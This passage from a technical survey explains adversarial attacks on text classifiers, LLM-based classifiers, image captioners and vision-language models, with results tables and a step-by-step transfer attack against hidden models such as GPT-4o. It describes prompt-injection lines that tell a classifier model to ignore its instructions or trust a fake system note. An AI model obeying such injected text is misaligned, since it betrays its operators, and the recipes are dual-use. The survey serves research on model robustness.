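Step 3 is the flip estimate written with embeddings. If the current word has embedding e and its replacement has embedding e′, the estimated change is (e′ − e) · gradient. The program looks for the replacement that makes this value smallest.

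For a classifier of film reviews, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes". With these three words in front of positive reviews, the classifier labelled most of them negative, and its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. Putting "comedy comedy blutarsky" in front of negative reviews lowered accuracy on them from 86.6% to 23.6%. The researchers excluded words that express an opinion, since changing the classification of a negative review by adding "amazing" would prove little. Longer sequences worked better. In the attack on positive reviews, one word lowered accuracy to 46% and ten words lowered it to 13%.

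They also attacked a task with three classes, where a wrong label is not necessarily the one the attacker chose. The classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (Entailment), contradicts it (Contradiction) or does neither (Neutral). Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the Entailment examples as Contradiction. The word also reduced the Entailment accuracy of a model not used in the search from 90.9% to 0.5%.

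Moving texts out of Contradiction was far harder. The five best triggers lowered accuracy there by an average of only 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues trace the triggers to known biases in the training data, so an attacker can probably exploit only the shortcuts in that data. "Nobody" is also a doubtful case because it is a negation, and adding it in front of some sentences could make Contradiction a defensible answer.

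The attacker runs the search once, and afterwards anyone can paste the phrase into a text without access to the model. The weakness is that phrases like "zoning tapping fiennes" don't occur in normal writing. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later work on sentiment classifiers, points out that simple checks can detect such phrases and tries to generate natural ones instead.

### Searching among whole sentences

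In *T3*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019) wanted the added text to be a proper sentence. Their attack uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into a vector and reconstruct the input from that vector. The autoencoder follows the sentence's dependency tree, which records which word depends on which. The encoder works from the individual words up to the root, and the decoder works from the root back down, writing one word at each node.

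The attack starts from a seed sentence, which can be any sentence in the review. The encoder turns it into vectors, and the attacker adjusts these by gradient descent to minimise the size of the change plus a margin loss for the chosen class. The decoder turns the adjusted vectors back into words, and the attacker puts the new sentence before the unchanged review. One version adjusts the vectors of individual words, and the other adjusts the root vector, which represents the whole sentence.

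In one example, the seed was "I kept expecting to see donkeys and chickens walking around", from a scathing review of a place near Las Vegas. The attack produced the same sentence with "chickens and chickens" in place of "donkeys and chickens". Adding that sentence at the front changed the classifier's prediction from the most negative rating to the most positive.

The experiments used Yelp reviews with one to five stars. The target was five stars for reviews with fewer than three, and one star for reviews with more than three. Wang and colleagues report both the success rate for the chosen class and the rate for any error, which few others do. These are the figures for a classifier built on BERT, a transformer language model from 2018. The T3 figures are for the version that adjusts single words.

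| Attack | Chosen class | Any error |
|---|---|---|
| T3, using the classifier's own gradients | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| T3, transferred from another classifier | 49.9% | 68.6% |
| Seq2Sick, adapted to classifiers and transferred | 21.8% | 51.0% |
| TextFooler | 4.2% | 31.8% |

Attacks that used gradients produced a chosen class almost as often as they produced any error, but for attacks without gradients the gap was wide. It is probably wider than the table suggests, because the any-error column gives the share of wrong answers after the attack, and the classifier was only 70.3% accurate before it. About 30% of answers were therefore already wrong, so TextFooler's 31.8% shows almost no effect. However, TextFooler could only edit the added sentence here, whereas it normally rewrites the whole text.

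Readers had more trouble with these texts than with HotFlip's misspellings. Their score for judging sentiment fell from 0.95 on the original reviews to 0.82 on the altered ones. Some of the added sentences may have changed the reviewer's apparent opinion, and the researchers suspect that the extra length also lowered the score. Readers preferred, by about two to one, the language of the version that adjusts the root, but that version was less effective against the classifiers.

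### Searching over probabilities instead of words

HotFlip and the trigger search move from one real text to another. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces GBDA, which instead adjusts a probability for every token at every position. GBDA keeps a table of scores with one row per position in the text and one column per token in the vocabulary, so a 50-token text and a 50,000-token vocabulary need 2.5 million scores. Softmax turns each row into probabilities, and drawing one token from each row gives a complete text.

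The attacker wants to adjust the scores so that the texts drawn from them fool the classifier. A program can draw a token by adding a kind of random noise called Gumbel noise to each score and taking the token with the highest result. But a slight change in a score usually doesn't change which token is chosen, so the gradient is zero and can't guide the adjustment.

The Gumbel-softmax trick replaces the single winner with a softmax of the noisy scores divided by a temperature T. Suppose three tokens have noisy scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the softmax gives them shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.25 the shares are 98%, 2% and almost nothing, which nearly selects a single token. The classifier receives a blend of the three embeddings in these proportions. The blend changes smoothly as the scores change, so gradients can flow back to the scores.

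GBDA then minimises a sum of three terms:

margin loss + weight₁ × unlikeliness of the text + weight₂ × difference in meaning

The second term comes from a language model and is high for text that reads badly. The third compares the vectors that a language model computes for the words of the old and new texts. After 100 rounds, the program draws up to 100 real texts and stops at the first that the classifier gets wrong. This final step guards against the problem that made Cheng and colleagues' embedding attack fail, where a blend of words works but the nearest real text doesn't.

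The attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 7.1% on DBpedia, the 14-class collection that Liang and colleagues used, and from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News. Each altered text took about 20 seconds to find. Texts drawn from a table optimised on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, also lowered BERT's accuracy on AG News to 8.8%, after an average of 107 queries to BERT.

Guo and colleagues count any wrong class as a success. Their margin loss compares the correct class with the highest-scoring other class. A targeted version would put the target in place of the correct class, as T3 does. The method allows this, but their results don't show how well it would work with 14 classes. TWGA, a later attack on translation systems, adapts GBDA to target a chosen word.

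GBDA's altered texts read well but can change the facts. In a news item about Turkey's talks with the European Union, the attack replaced Turkey with Barcelona and "European Commission" with "eurozone Union", and the classifier's label changed from World to Business. A reader would probably still label it World. In another item, about the growing number of personal computers, "computers" became "consumers" and the label changed from Science to Business. The original was a market forecast from a research firm, so Business seems a reasonable label for either version.

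### Scoring words without gradients

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, a black-box attack that ranks the words in a text by importance and misspells the top ones. One way of scoring a word closely resembles Liang and colleagues' blanking test, but uses a marker for unknown words instead of blanks. Another compares the classifier's score for the text up to and including the word with its score for the text before it. The program then misspells the chosen words at random by swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting a letter.

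With at most 30 edits, the best variant cut the accuracy of a word-level classifier on DBpedia from 98.7% to 25.3%. The accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' character-level network on the same collection fell only from 98.4% to 74.9%. A word-level classifier treats every word missing from its dictionary, such as "Texm" or "herat", as the same unknown word, so misspelling a word has the same effect as deleting it. A character-level network still receives most of the word's letters.

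That also suggests why this approach suits untargeted attacks better. Erasing words removes evidence for the current class but adds none for a chosen one, so the remaining words determine the new class. Gao and colleagues define both kinds of attack but test only the untargeted kind. To get a particular class, a black-box attacker would need to see that class's probability and score words and replacements by their effect on it.

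The main burden of these attacks is the number of queries they need. Scoring every word takes about one query per word, and film reviews in the widely used IMDB collection average 215 words, according to *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025). Searching for replacements takes further queries. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, TextFooler needed 1,134 queries per IMDB review.

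### Classifiers built on large language models

Many classifiers are now general language models that receive a text and a list of labels in a prompt. The provider usually reveals only the answer, without probabilities. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 under these conditions in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*.

The attacker collects the model's labels for 50 texts, sorts the texts and labels into three clusters, and trains a small surrogate model to predict the cluster. For each new text, the attacker picks the cluster furthest from it in meaning, finds the words whose removal most increases that cluster's probability on the surrogate, and replaces them with synonyms that increase it further. In "Mike hate this awful food", for example, "hate" becomes "abhor". The attacker queries the real model about the new text only after making these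 replacements, either once or up to five times.

| Task | Queries per text | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six emotions | 1 | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| Six emotions | up to 5 | 63.7% | 75.2% |
| Five grades of sentiment | 1 | 32.0% | 50.8% |
| Five grades of sentiment | up to 5 | 56.1% | 80.7% |

The newer model was easier to attack in every row. But the table shows how often the answer changed at all, so a move from "positive" to "very positive" counts. A move from "joy" to "happy" would also count, even though "happy" isn't on the list of labels. Aiming at a chosen cluster on the surrogate raised the attack's average success rate from about 37% to 46%. But Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often the real model's answer landed in that cluster, so the success rate for a chosen label could be much lower.

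Other recent tests also count any error as a success. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models to rewrite spam, fake news and abusive comments until GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B misclassifies them. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency* includes a classifier built on Llama 3 among its targets, and its attack stops as soon as the classifier makes an error.

The best evidence on model size comes from tasks with two classes, where any wrong answer is the class the attacker wants. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters from two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, for *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Their strongest attack adds ten tokens to the end of a text and improves them much as the trigger search does, but separately for each text.

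Larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. For film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. For spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help on film reviews but not on spam. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that give a text a score instead of a class. The middle of three sizes, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the most robust, and sentence-insertion attacks worked better as size increased.

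A larger model does take more computation to attack, because every query takes more. Howe and colleagues found that success rises smoothly with the computation an attacker uses. For the Pythia spam classifiers, a success rate of 50% took about a millionth of the computation used for the model's original training. Those models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so attacking one email took about as much computation as training on 300,000 tokens. That is practical for an attacker with one valuable message, but a spammer who attacked a million messages this way would need about as much computation as the original training.

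Simple edits take far less effort but often fail. In *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), the language model Mixtral still recognised 95.9% to 99.5% of spam text messages after several kinds of manipulation. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) found that word substitutions, extra spaces and a short harmless phrase rarely got spam past DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. But in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025), a "magic word" at the start of a message got all the spam past classifiers built on GPT-2 and BERT. The same word at the end got 1.5% to 5.4% through, hardly more than without it.

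If the classifier is a prompted language model, the attacker can also write the desired label into the text as an instruction, which was not an option with older classifiers. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) tests this on AG News articles and DBpedia entries, with labels chosen in advance. One added line tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and gives the "correct answer". Another is a fake system note that editors have verified the article's category, and a third is just a hashtag with the target label's name.

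The attacker needs no gradients, surrogate model or search, and can use the same line for any class by changing one word. The article is unchanged, so its correct class is still known. The model's confidence often differs between hijacked and ordinary texts, but not reliably enough to block the attack.

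## Forcing a chosen caption or chosen words from an image captioner

The search is simpler with a photograph than with text, because the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps. But the output is harder to control because it is a whole sentence instead of a single class.

Chen and colleagues called their method Show-and-Fool and described it as the first work on adversarial examples for image captioning. Three months earlier, *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017) had attacked models that combine images and language. But according to *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019), that attack treated a whole sentence as a single label. Show-and-Fool sets a separate target for each word and also allows keyword attacks.

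### Keeping every pixel in range

Show-and-Fool minimises the attack loss times a weight c, plus the squared L2 size of the change. The pixel values run from −1 to 1, and an optimiser that adds and subtracts freely could push them out of that range. Chen and colleagues prevent this with a change of variables that Carlini and Wagner had used on image classifiers. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and arctanh reverses it. The attacker converts each original pixel into y = arctanh(pixel) and then optimises a new number w:

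altered pixel = tanh(y + w)

At w = 0 the pixel keeps its original value. A pixel with value 0.9 has y = 1.47, so w = 0.5 raises it to 0.96, and even w = 5 leaves it just below 1. The optimiser can therefore use any w and still produce a valid image.

Carlini and Wagner point out that clipping stray pixels back into range after each step, the obvious alternative, disrupts optimisers whose next step depends on earlier ones. Clipping inside the loss instead makes the gradient zero once a pixel has gone too far, so the pixel can get stuck. In their tests on handwritten digits, however, all three methods gave similar results with the best loss functions.

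### A loss for a whole sentence

The probability of a caption is the product of the probabilities of its words, each computed from the image and the words before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives the simpler of Show-and-Fool's two losses:

log-probability loss = −(log P(first word) + log P(second word) + … + log P(end symbol))

To compute this, the attacker feeds the decoder the target caption. If the target is "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed", the decoder receives "A brown" as the preceding words when scoring "teddy", even if it would have written something else for the current image. A single run of the decoder then gives the loss for every word, and the gradient passes back through the decoder and the encoder to the pixels.

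Computing the logits from target words that the model hasn't yet produced works for greedy decoding. If each target word has the highest logit after the preceding target words, the decoder picks the first word correctly, so its second step receives the input that the attacker assumed, and the same holds for each later step. With beam search, another sentence could still have a higher total probability. Chen and colleagues list the model's top three captions for their examples, which greedy decoding couldn't supply. They counted an attack as successful only when the resulting caption matched the target exactly.

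They derive their other loss by writing out the logarithm of the softmax:

log P(word) = logit of the word − log(sum of e^logit over the vocabulary)

They wrongly call the last term, the normaliser, a constant and conclude that the most probable caption is the one with the largest sum of logits. The normaliser changes with the image, as Xu and colleagues point out, and also with the preceding words, so it differs between captions of the same image.

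For example, in a hypothetical vocabulary of two words, the target has a logit of 3 and its rival has a logit of 2, which gives the target a probability of 73%. If a change to the image raises the target's logit to 5 and the rival's to 7, the target's probability falls to 12% even though its logit has risen.

The margin loss, which Chen and colleagues used for their main results, doesn't depend on this step. It subtracts one logit from another at the same position, where both words have the same normaliser, so the normaliser cancels. In the example, the rival's lead goes from −1 to 2, which correctly reflects the setback. Chen and colleagues set ε = 1. In their published formula, the sum over word positions stops just before the end symbol, so the margin loss, unlike the log-probability loss, doesn't encourage the caption to end where the target does.

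Chen and colleagues recommend the margin loss for testing captioners in general, because some defences push probabilities very close to 0 or 1. The derivative of a word's probability p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p), which is near 0 when p is near 0 or 1. But the derivative of log p with respect to the same logit is 1 − p, which stays close to 1 while the target word is unlikely. An attack using the log-probability loss should therefore stall only if the computer rounds a tiny probability down to zero.

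### Forcing words without choosing the sentence

For a keyword attack, the attacker computes a keyword's margin loss at every position in the caption and keeps only the smallest. The optimiser then works on the position where the keyword is closest to being the top-scoring word, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a position in advance. With several keywords, the attacker adds up the smallest loss for each.

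When only certain words are chosen, there is no target sentence to feed the decoder, so Chen and colleagues start with the caption the model gave the original photograph. After every five optimisation steps, they run the decoder on the altered image and replace the old caption with the new one. Without these updates, the logits would soon be based on a caption the model no longer produces.

Keywords can also compete for the same position. Suppose the attacker wants both "dog" and "cat", with ε = 1. The logits below are invented.

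| Position | dog | cat | Best other word | Margin loss for dog | Margin loss for cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

Both keywords have their smallest loss at position 1, and the two losses add up to 0. Each keyword is the other's strongest competitor there, so any small change that lowers one loss raises the other by the same amount. The gradient of the sum is therefore zero and the optimiser makes no further progress, although a successful attack would bring the sum down to −2. The caption would contain "dog" but probably not "cat".

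Chen and colleagues solve this with what they call a gate. When one keyword has the highest logit at a position, the gate replaces the other keywords' losses there with a very large number. In the example, "dog" has the highest logit at position 1, so the smallest remaining loss for "cat" is 1.3, at position 3. The sum is now 1.1, and the optimiser can lower it by raising the logit of "cat" at position 3. Running the decoder again shows whether the caption contains both words.

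In one example, the original caption was "A cake that is sitting on a table" and the keywords were "dog", "cat" and "frisbee". After the attack, the model's caption was "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee".

### How often it worked

The photographs came from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions written by people. For each of 1,000 images, Chen and colleagues chose another image at random and used Show-and-Tell's caption for it as the target. They used the model's own captions because a captioner trained without passive sentences, for example, can't be expected to write one.

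This makes the targets relatively easy. According to *Show and Tell* (2016), by the model's developers, 80% of the model's top captions appear word for word in the training data. The success rates therefore apply to sentences the model readily writes about some photograph, and a sentence the attacker made up could be much harder to force. The keywords also came from such captions, so they usually fit a single scene, like "tub", "bathroom" and "sink".

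| Target | Success, margin loss | Distortion | Success, log-probability loss | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact caption | 95.8% | 2.21 | 95.4% | 1.86 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.59 | 99.2% | 1.31 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.36 | 96.9% | 2.02 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.63 | 95.7% | 2.12 |

Distortion here is the L2 size of the change, averaged over the successful attacks. The encoder, Inception-v3, takes 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. A distortion of 2.21 typically changes each number by about half a brightness step. Carlini and Wagner note that rounding to whole brightness steps can weaken an attack with changes this small, so they count successes only after rounding. Chen and colleagues don't mention rounding, and their attacks might succeed slightly less often once the images are saved as ordinary files.

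The log-probability loss needed 14% to 19% less distortion in every row, so the margin loss had no advantage on this undefended model. Forcing an exact caption took less distortion than forcing two keywords, even though it fixes every word, so the number of acceptable outputs is evidently a poor guide to how hard a target is. The exact caption is probably easier because it is already a sentence the model can produce, in which each correct word makes the next one more likely. In a keyword attack, the optimiser also has to find such a sentence.

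Many failed attacks still produced captions close to the target. In the 4.2% of cases where the exact caption never appeared, the BLEU score between the model's captions and the target was 0.415 at a weight of c = 10. Raising the weight to 10,000 left the score almost unchanged, at 0.417, but increased the distortion from 3.4 to 23.3. The scores probably overstate the attack's success a little, because they use the model's top five captions instead of only the first.

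When the three-keyword attack failed at the highest weight, every caption still contained at least one keyword, and 59% contained two. Chen and colleagues' percentages for these failures are all multiples of 1/29, so there must have been 29 failures. At a failure rate of 4.0%, the three-keyword test would then have covered about 725 images rather than 1,000.

An attack took 38 seconds per 1,000 optimisation steps on one graphics card, or about three minutes for the five rounds used to find a good weight. Show-and-Tell is an old and simple model, but *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that white-box attacks towards chosen captions still work on newer models such as LLaVA, which combines a language model with an image encoder.

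### Fixing words in chosen positions

A keyword attack leaves the position of each word to the model. Xu and colleagues gave the attacker more control by letting them fix the words at some positions and leave the others open. In one example, the target was "A baseball player is … a bat on … field", and the model completed it as "A baseball player is swinging a bat on a field". In another, the attacker fixed only "is holding" for a photograph of an aeroplane, and the caption became "A small airplane is holding a red and yellow kite".

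The open words are latent variables, which are unspecified quantities that affect the result. The probability of the fixed words is a sum over every way of filling the gaps. Suppose the attacker fixes "a … dog", and after "a" the decoder gives "brown" a probability of 0.5 and "small" 0.3. Suppose also that "dog" has a probability of 0.4 after "brown" and 0.6 after "small". These two fillings contribute 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.38 to the probability of the fixed words, and every other filling adds a little more.

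Three gaps and a vocabulary of 10,000 words would allow a trillion fillings. Xu and colleagues keep only the three likeliest words for each gap, which leaves 27. Their main method, generalised expectation maximisation (GEM), then alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the image as it is and estimate how likely each candidate word is in each gap.
2. Keep those estimates and change the image so that the fixed words become more likely on average across the fillings, with a penalty for the size of the change.

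They also tried a margin method that fills each gap in the target caption with the most likely word, finds the strongest competing caption, and widens the difference in log-probability between the completed target and that competitor. This method compares complete captions, each with its own preceding words, whereas Show-and-Fool's margin loss compares individual words that could follow the target's preceding words.

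Xu and colleagues attacked three captioners, using five target captions for each of 1,000 images. Show-Attend-and-Tell uses an attention mechanism, which lets the decoder focus on different parts of the image as it generates the caption. SCST has a similar structure but was also trained with reinforcement learning. These are the success rates for GEM.

| Captioner | Every word fixed | One word open | Two open | Three open | Only one word fixed |
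|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | 99.3% | 91.5% | 75.9% | 56.0% | 89.1% |
| SCST | 99.2% | 91.7% | 74.4% | 51.8% | 63.4% |
| Show-and-Tell | 44.0% | 50.3% | 40.9% | 34.1% | 46.1% |

On the two stronger captioners, leaving words open made the attack harder, just as Chen and colleagues needed more distortion for two keywords than for a full caption. Xu and colleagues explain that uncertainty about an open word carries over to the fixed words after it. The margin method worked better with several open words, reaching 75.3% on Show-Attend-and-Tell with three.

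Show-and-Tell was much harder to attack in these tests. Its decoder receives the image only once, before the first word, while the other two use image features at every step. The gradient from a late word therefore has to pass back through all the earlier steps, and attacks succeeded less often for words later in the caption. But this structure can't fully explain the difficulty, because Chen and colleagues had forced exact captions from Show-and-Tell 95.8% of the time.

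Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on the copy of Show-and-Tell that Chen and colleagues had used, this time with one fixed weight for all images. GEM succeeded in 71.3% of cases, Show-and-Fool's margin loss in 65.9%, and maximising the target's logits without the normaliser in 52.3%. The search for a suitable weight for each image probably accounts for much of the difference between 65.9% and 95.8%.

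Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't establish that GEM is better. GEM also changed the images more, with a distortion of 2.35 against 1.74 on a pixel scale half as wide as Chen and colleagues'. Xu and colleagues set the required lead ε to 10,000, the default in the published code, whereas the value in Chen and colleagues' paper is 1. No word is likely to lead by 10,000, so the margin loss would never have reached its floor.

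Xu and colleagues also ran a small test of sentence style on three captioners. Only Show-Attend-and-Tell produced the passive target "A frisbee is played by a young boy on the beach". SCST generated "A frisbee is playing with a frisbee on the beach", and Show-and-Tell generated a caption about a man playing frisbee with a dog. None produced a target containing the clause "which is orange". The test used only one example of each style, but it hints that a captioner's usual grammar limits what an attacker can force, which supports Chen and colleagues' reason for choosing captions the model had already generated.

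### Attacking only the image encoder

The encoder of Show-and-Tell is an image classifier without its final layer, so Chen and colleagues tested whether fooling the classifier would make the decoder describe the wrong object. They attacked 800 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using Carlini and Wagner's attack and an iterative version of FGSM, which takes many small steps instead of one. Both attacks made the classifier give the chosen label every time.

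The captions changed far less often. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the caption contained any word from the target label or from up to five levels of broader terms, so "food" would count for broccoli. Even so, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded in only 22.4% of cases. Iterative FGSM reached 34.5%, with a distortion of 15.6. Some of these successes may be coincidences, since a broad term can appear in a caption without any attack.

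In *CAPatch*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) got similar results with visible patches that made a classifier label images as a bus or a bird. A captioner using the same type of encoder mentioned a bus in 40.4% of captions and a bird in 32.1%, as in "A horse is eating a large bird in the grass". When they instead optimised the patch against the whole captioning system, a printed patch covering 5% of the image led to a completely irrelevant caption in 73.1% of cases.

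The classifier's label is a poor target because the decoder receives features from a hidden layer instead, and an attack can change the label while leaving much of the information in those features intact. Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues therefore target the features directly in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (2021). Their attacker needs to know the encoder but not the decoder, and chooses a target image instead of a target sentence. If the altered photograph has the same features as the target image, the decoder should generate the same caption for both.

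Aafaq and colleagues train a second network, a generator, to produce the change. Its output goes on top of the photograph. The encoder computes features for the result and for the target image, and training reduces the squared distance between the two sets. The generator works from a fixed pattern of random numbers and doesn't receive the photograph, which suggests that it makes the same change to every photograph once trained. They train a separate generator for each class of source images.

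Show-and-Tell gave the altered photograph exactly the target image's caption in 31.9% of cases at a distortion of 1.76, and in 64.1% at 6.56. The attack was slightly more successful on Show-Attend-and-Tell, at 39.3% to 66.7%. Xu and colleagues had found a large gap between the two models, and Aafaq and colleagues suggest that their own attack avoids this problem because no gradient has to pass through the decoder. When they compare their results with Show-and-Fool's encoder-only tests, they give 66.7% for Show-and-Tell, but their detailed results list that figure for Show-Attend-and-Tell. The correct figure of 64.1% is still almost twice Show-and-Fool's 34.5%, under a much stricter definition of success.

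Their looser measure is harder to interpret. It counts a caption as successful if its METEOR score, which also credits synonyms, exceeds 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25. At the lowest threshold, the success rate on Show-and-Tell reached 90.1%. For the target "A black and white dog sits next to a bottle on the ground", the caption "a dog that is laying down on ground" passed. For comparison, *Show and Tell* gives a METEOR score of about 0.09 for random captions, and Chen and colleagues measured 0.30 between two captioners describing the same unaltered photographs. A score just above 0.15 therefore often means that the caption shares the target's subject but little else.

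### Transfer to another captioner

Chen and colleagues tested whether images made to attack Show-and-Tell also work on Show-Attend-and-Tell. They compared BLEU scores rather than requiring the exact caption, because two captioners often describe even an ordinary photograph differently. A successful transfer should bring the second model's caption close to the target and far from its caption for the original image. The two models' captions for the same unaltered image had a BLEU score of about 0.35, which is a reasonable upper limit for the match with the target.

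| Loss and weight | Distortion | BLEU with the target | BLEU with the original caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, ε = 1, c = 10 | 3.3 | 0.109 | 0.203 |
| Margin, ε = 1, c = 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.198 | 0.077 |
| Margin, ε = 5, c = 1,000 | 11.0 | 0.240 | 0.068 |
| Margin, ε = 10, c = 1,000 | 21.8 | 0.245 | 0.066 |
| Log-probability, c = 1,000 | 10.9 | 0.207 | 0.095 |

At the weakest setting, the second model's captions were still closer to the original than to the target. Stronger settings reversed this but also changed the image more. The best transfer had a distortion of 21.8, which corresponds to a typical change of five brightness steps and is about ten times the distortion of the attacks on Show-and-Tell itself. The last increase in distortion, from 11.0 to 21.8, improved the score by only 0.005.

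At a distortion of about 11, the margin loss brought captions closer to the target than the log-probability loss did. This is probably because the margin loss requires each target word to score well above the alternatives on the first model, so the word is more likely to still score highest on the second model despite the differences between them.

Chen and colleagues describe the best score, 0.245, as close to the upper limit of 0.35, although it is only about 70% of that limit. Their examples show more clearly what transferred. Show-and-Tell gave an altered photograph of a bathroom the target caption, "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", and Show-Attend-and-Tell captioned it "A man on a surfboard in the air". In another example, the target "A pizza sitting on top of a white plate" became "A white and white slice of pizza on a table".

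This test favoured the attacker because both captioners used Inception-v3 as their encoder and were trained on the same photographs. Chen and colleagues report that their images can also fool a third captioner, NeuralTalk2, but they raised the average distortion to 38 for that attack, a typical change of about nine brightness steps.

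## Forcing captions from today's vision-language models

Attackers now target large vision-language models such as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions about pictures in free text. The developers don't disclose which image encoders these models use, and they keep the weights private, so attackers can't use Show-and-Fool's losses.

Attackers therefore change the image's features instead. Aafaq and colleagues did this in 2021 using the encoder of the captioner they were attacking. Newer attacks use freely downloadable encoders, mostly versions of CLIP, as surrogates. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The attacker alters the photograph to move its vector towards that of a target picture or sentence, and hopes the change transfers to the hidden model. The usual measure of the match is cosine similarity,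 which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

### Matching a sentence or a picture

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) began this line of work with an attack now known as AttackVLM. The attacker picks a target sentence. One version moves the photograph's vector towards the sentence's vector. The other has an image generator such as Stable Diffusion illustrate the sentence, then moves the photograph's vector towards the illustration's. Both versions take 100 gradient steps and change no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

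On the surrogates, matching the target sentence directly gave much higher similarity scores than matching the illustration. With one CLIP encoder, the altered photograph's similarity to the sentence was 0.570 when the attacker matched the sentence and 0.302 when the attacker matched the illustration. The illustration itself scored only 0.313, so the photograph that scored 0.570 probably exploited quirks of that encoder, which other models may not share.

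The tests on other models support this. Zhao, Pang and colleagues asked each model what the altered photograph showed and used CLIP's text encoders to compare its answer with the target sentence. These are the average similarities.

| Model | Unaltered photograph | Matched to the sentence | Matched to the illustration | Illustration, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
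| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

The first column shows that even an unrelated answer scores around 0.4, so without queries the attack did almost nothing to LLaVA or Img2Prompt. The two models it affected most may have been close relatives of the surrogates. According to Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, UniDiffuser reads images through a CLIP encoder of its own, and Zhao, Pang and colleagues used BLIP as a surrogate as well as a victim. (BLIP and BLIP-2 have identical scores for sentence matching with every text encoder, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.)

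The paper calls the success rate high, but it mainly reports these similarity scores and sets no threshold for success. In one good result, the original picture showed an avocado-shaped armchair and the target was "a hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911". BLIP-2 described the altered picture as a pencil drawing of a sports car.

### Attacking with only the output text

The last column of the table comes from an attacker who can also query the hidden model, but sees only the text it returns. The attacker starts with the image that matches the illustration, adds a faint random pattern to it, and asks the model for a new description. A text encoder then measures whether the description has moved closer to the target sentence. After 100 patterns, the attacker can estimate the gradient:

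estimated gradient = average of (change in similarity ÷ size of the pattern) × pattern

Suppose the current similarity is 0.50, one pattern raises it to 0.53, and another lowers it to 0.49. The estimate then points along the first pattern and away from the second, which gets a third as much weight. Eight such steps take roughly 800 queries per image. The gains were largest where transfer had failed, and Img2Prompt's score rose from 0.476 to 0.791.

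*Ask, Attend, Attack* (NeurIPS 2024) also works from the output text alone. It uses an evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the most successful changes, and alters only the regions of the image that matter most. Wang, Luo and colleagues consider query-based attacks often impractical against large models because each query takes time and costs money. Most recent work has therefore tried to make attacks transfer well enough that they need no queries.

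### One transfer attack, step by step

AttackVLM did very badly against commercial models. When Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, ran it against GPT-4o with twice the original pixel budget, it succeeded with 2 images out of 100. Their own attack, M-Attack, succeeded with 95. It works like this:

1. Take a photograph, resized to 224 × 224 pixels, and a target image.
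2. Cut a random piece covering 50% to 100% of the photograph and enlarge it to full size. Do the same with the target image.
3. Run both pieces through three CLIP encoders, which divide an image into patches 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide, and average the three cosine similarities.
4. Compute the gradient of this average, and move each pixel value in the piece by one brightness step in the direction that raises the similarity.
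5. Trim any change that exceeds the budget of 16 brightness steps.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new random pieces, 300 times in all.
7. Send the finished image to the hidden model and ask for a description.

The hidden model plays no part until the last step. On one consumer graphics card, building an image takes about 22 seconds.

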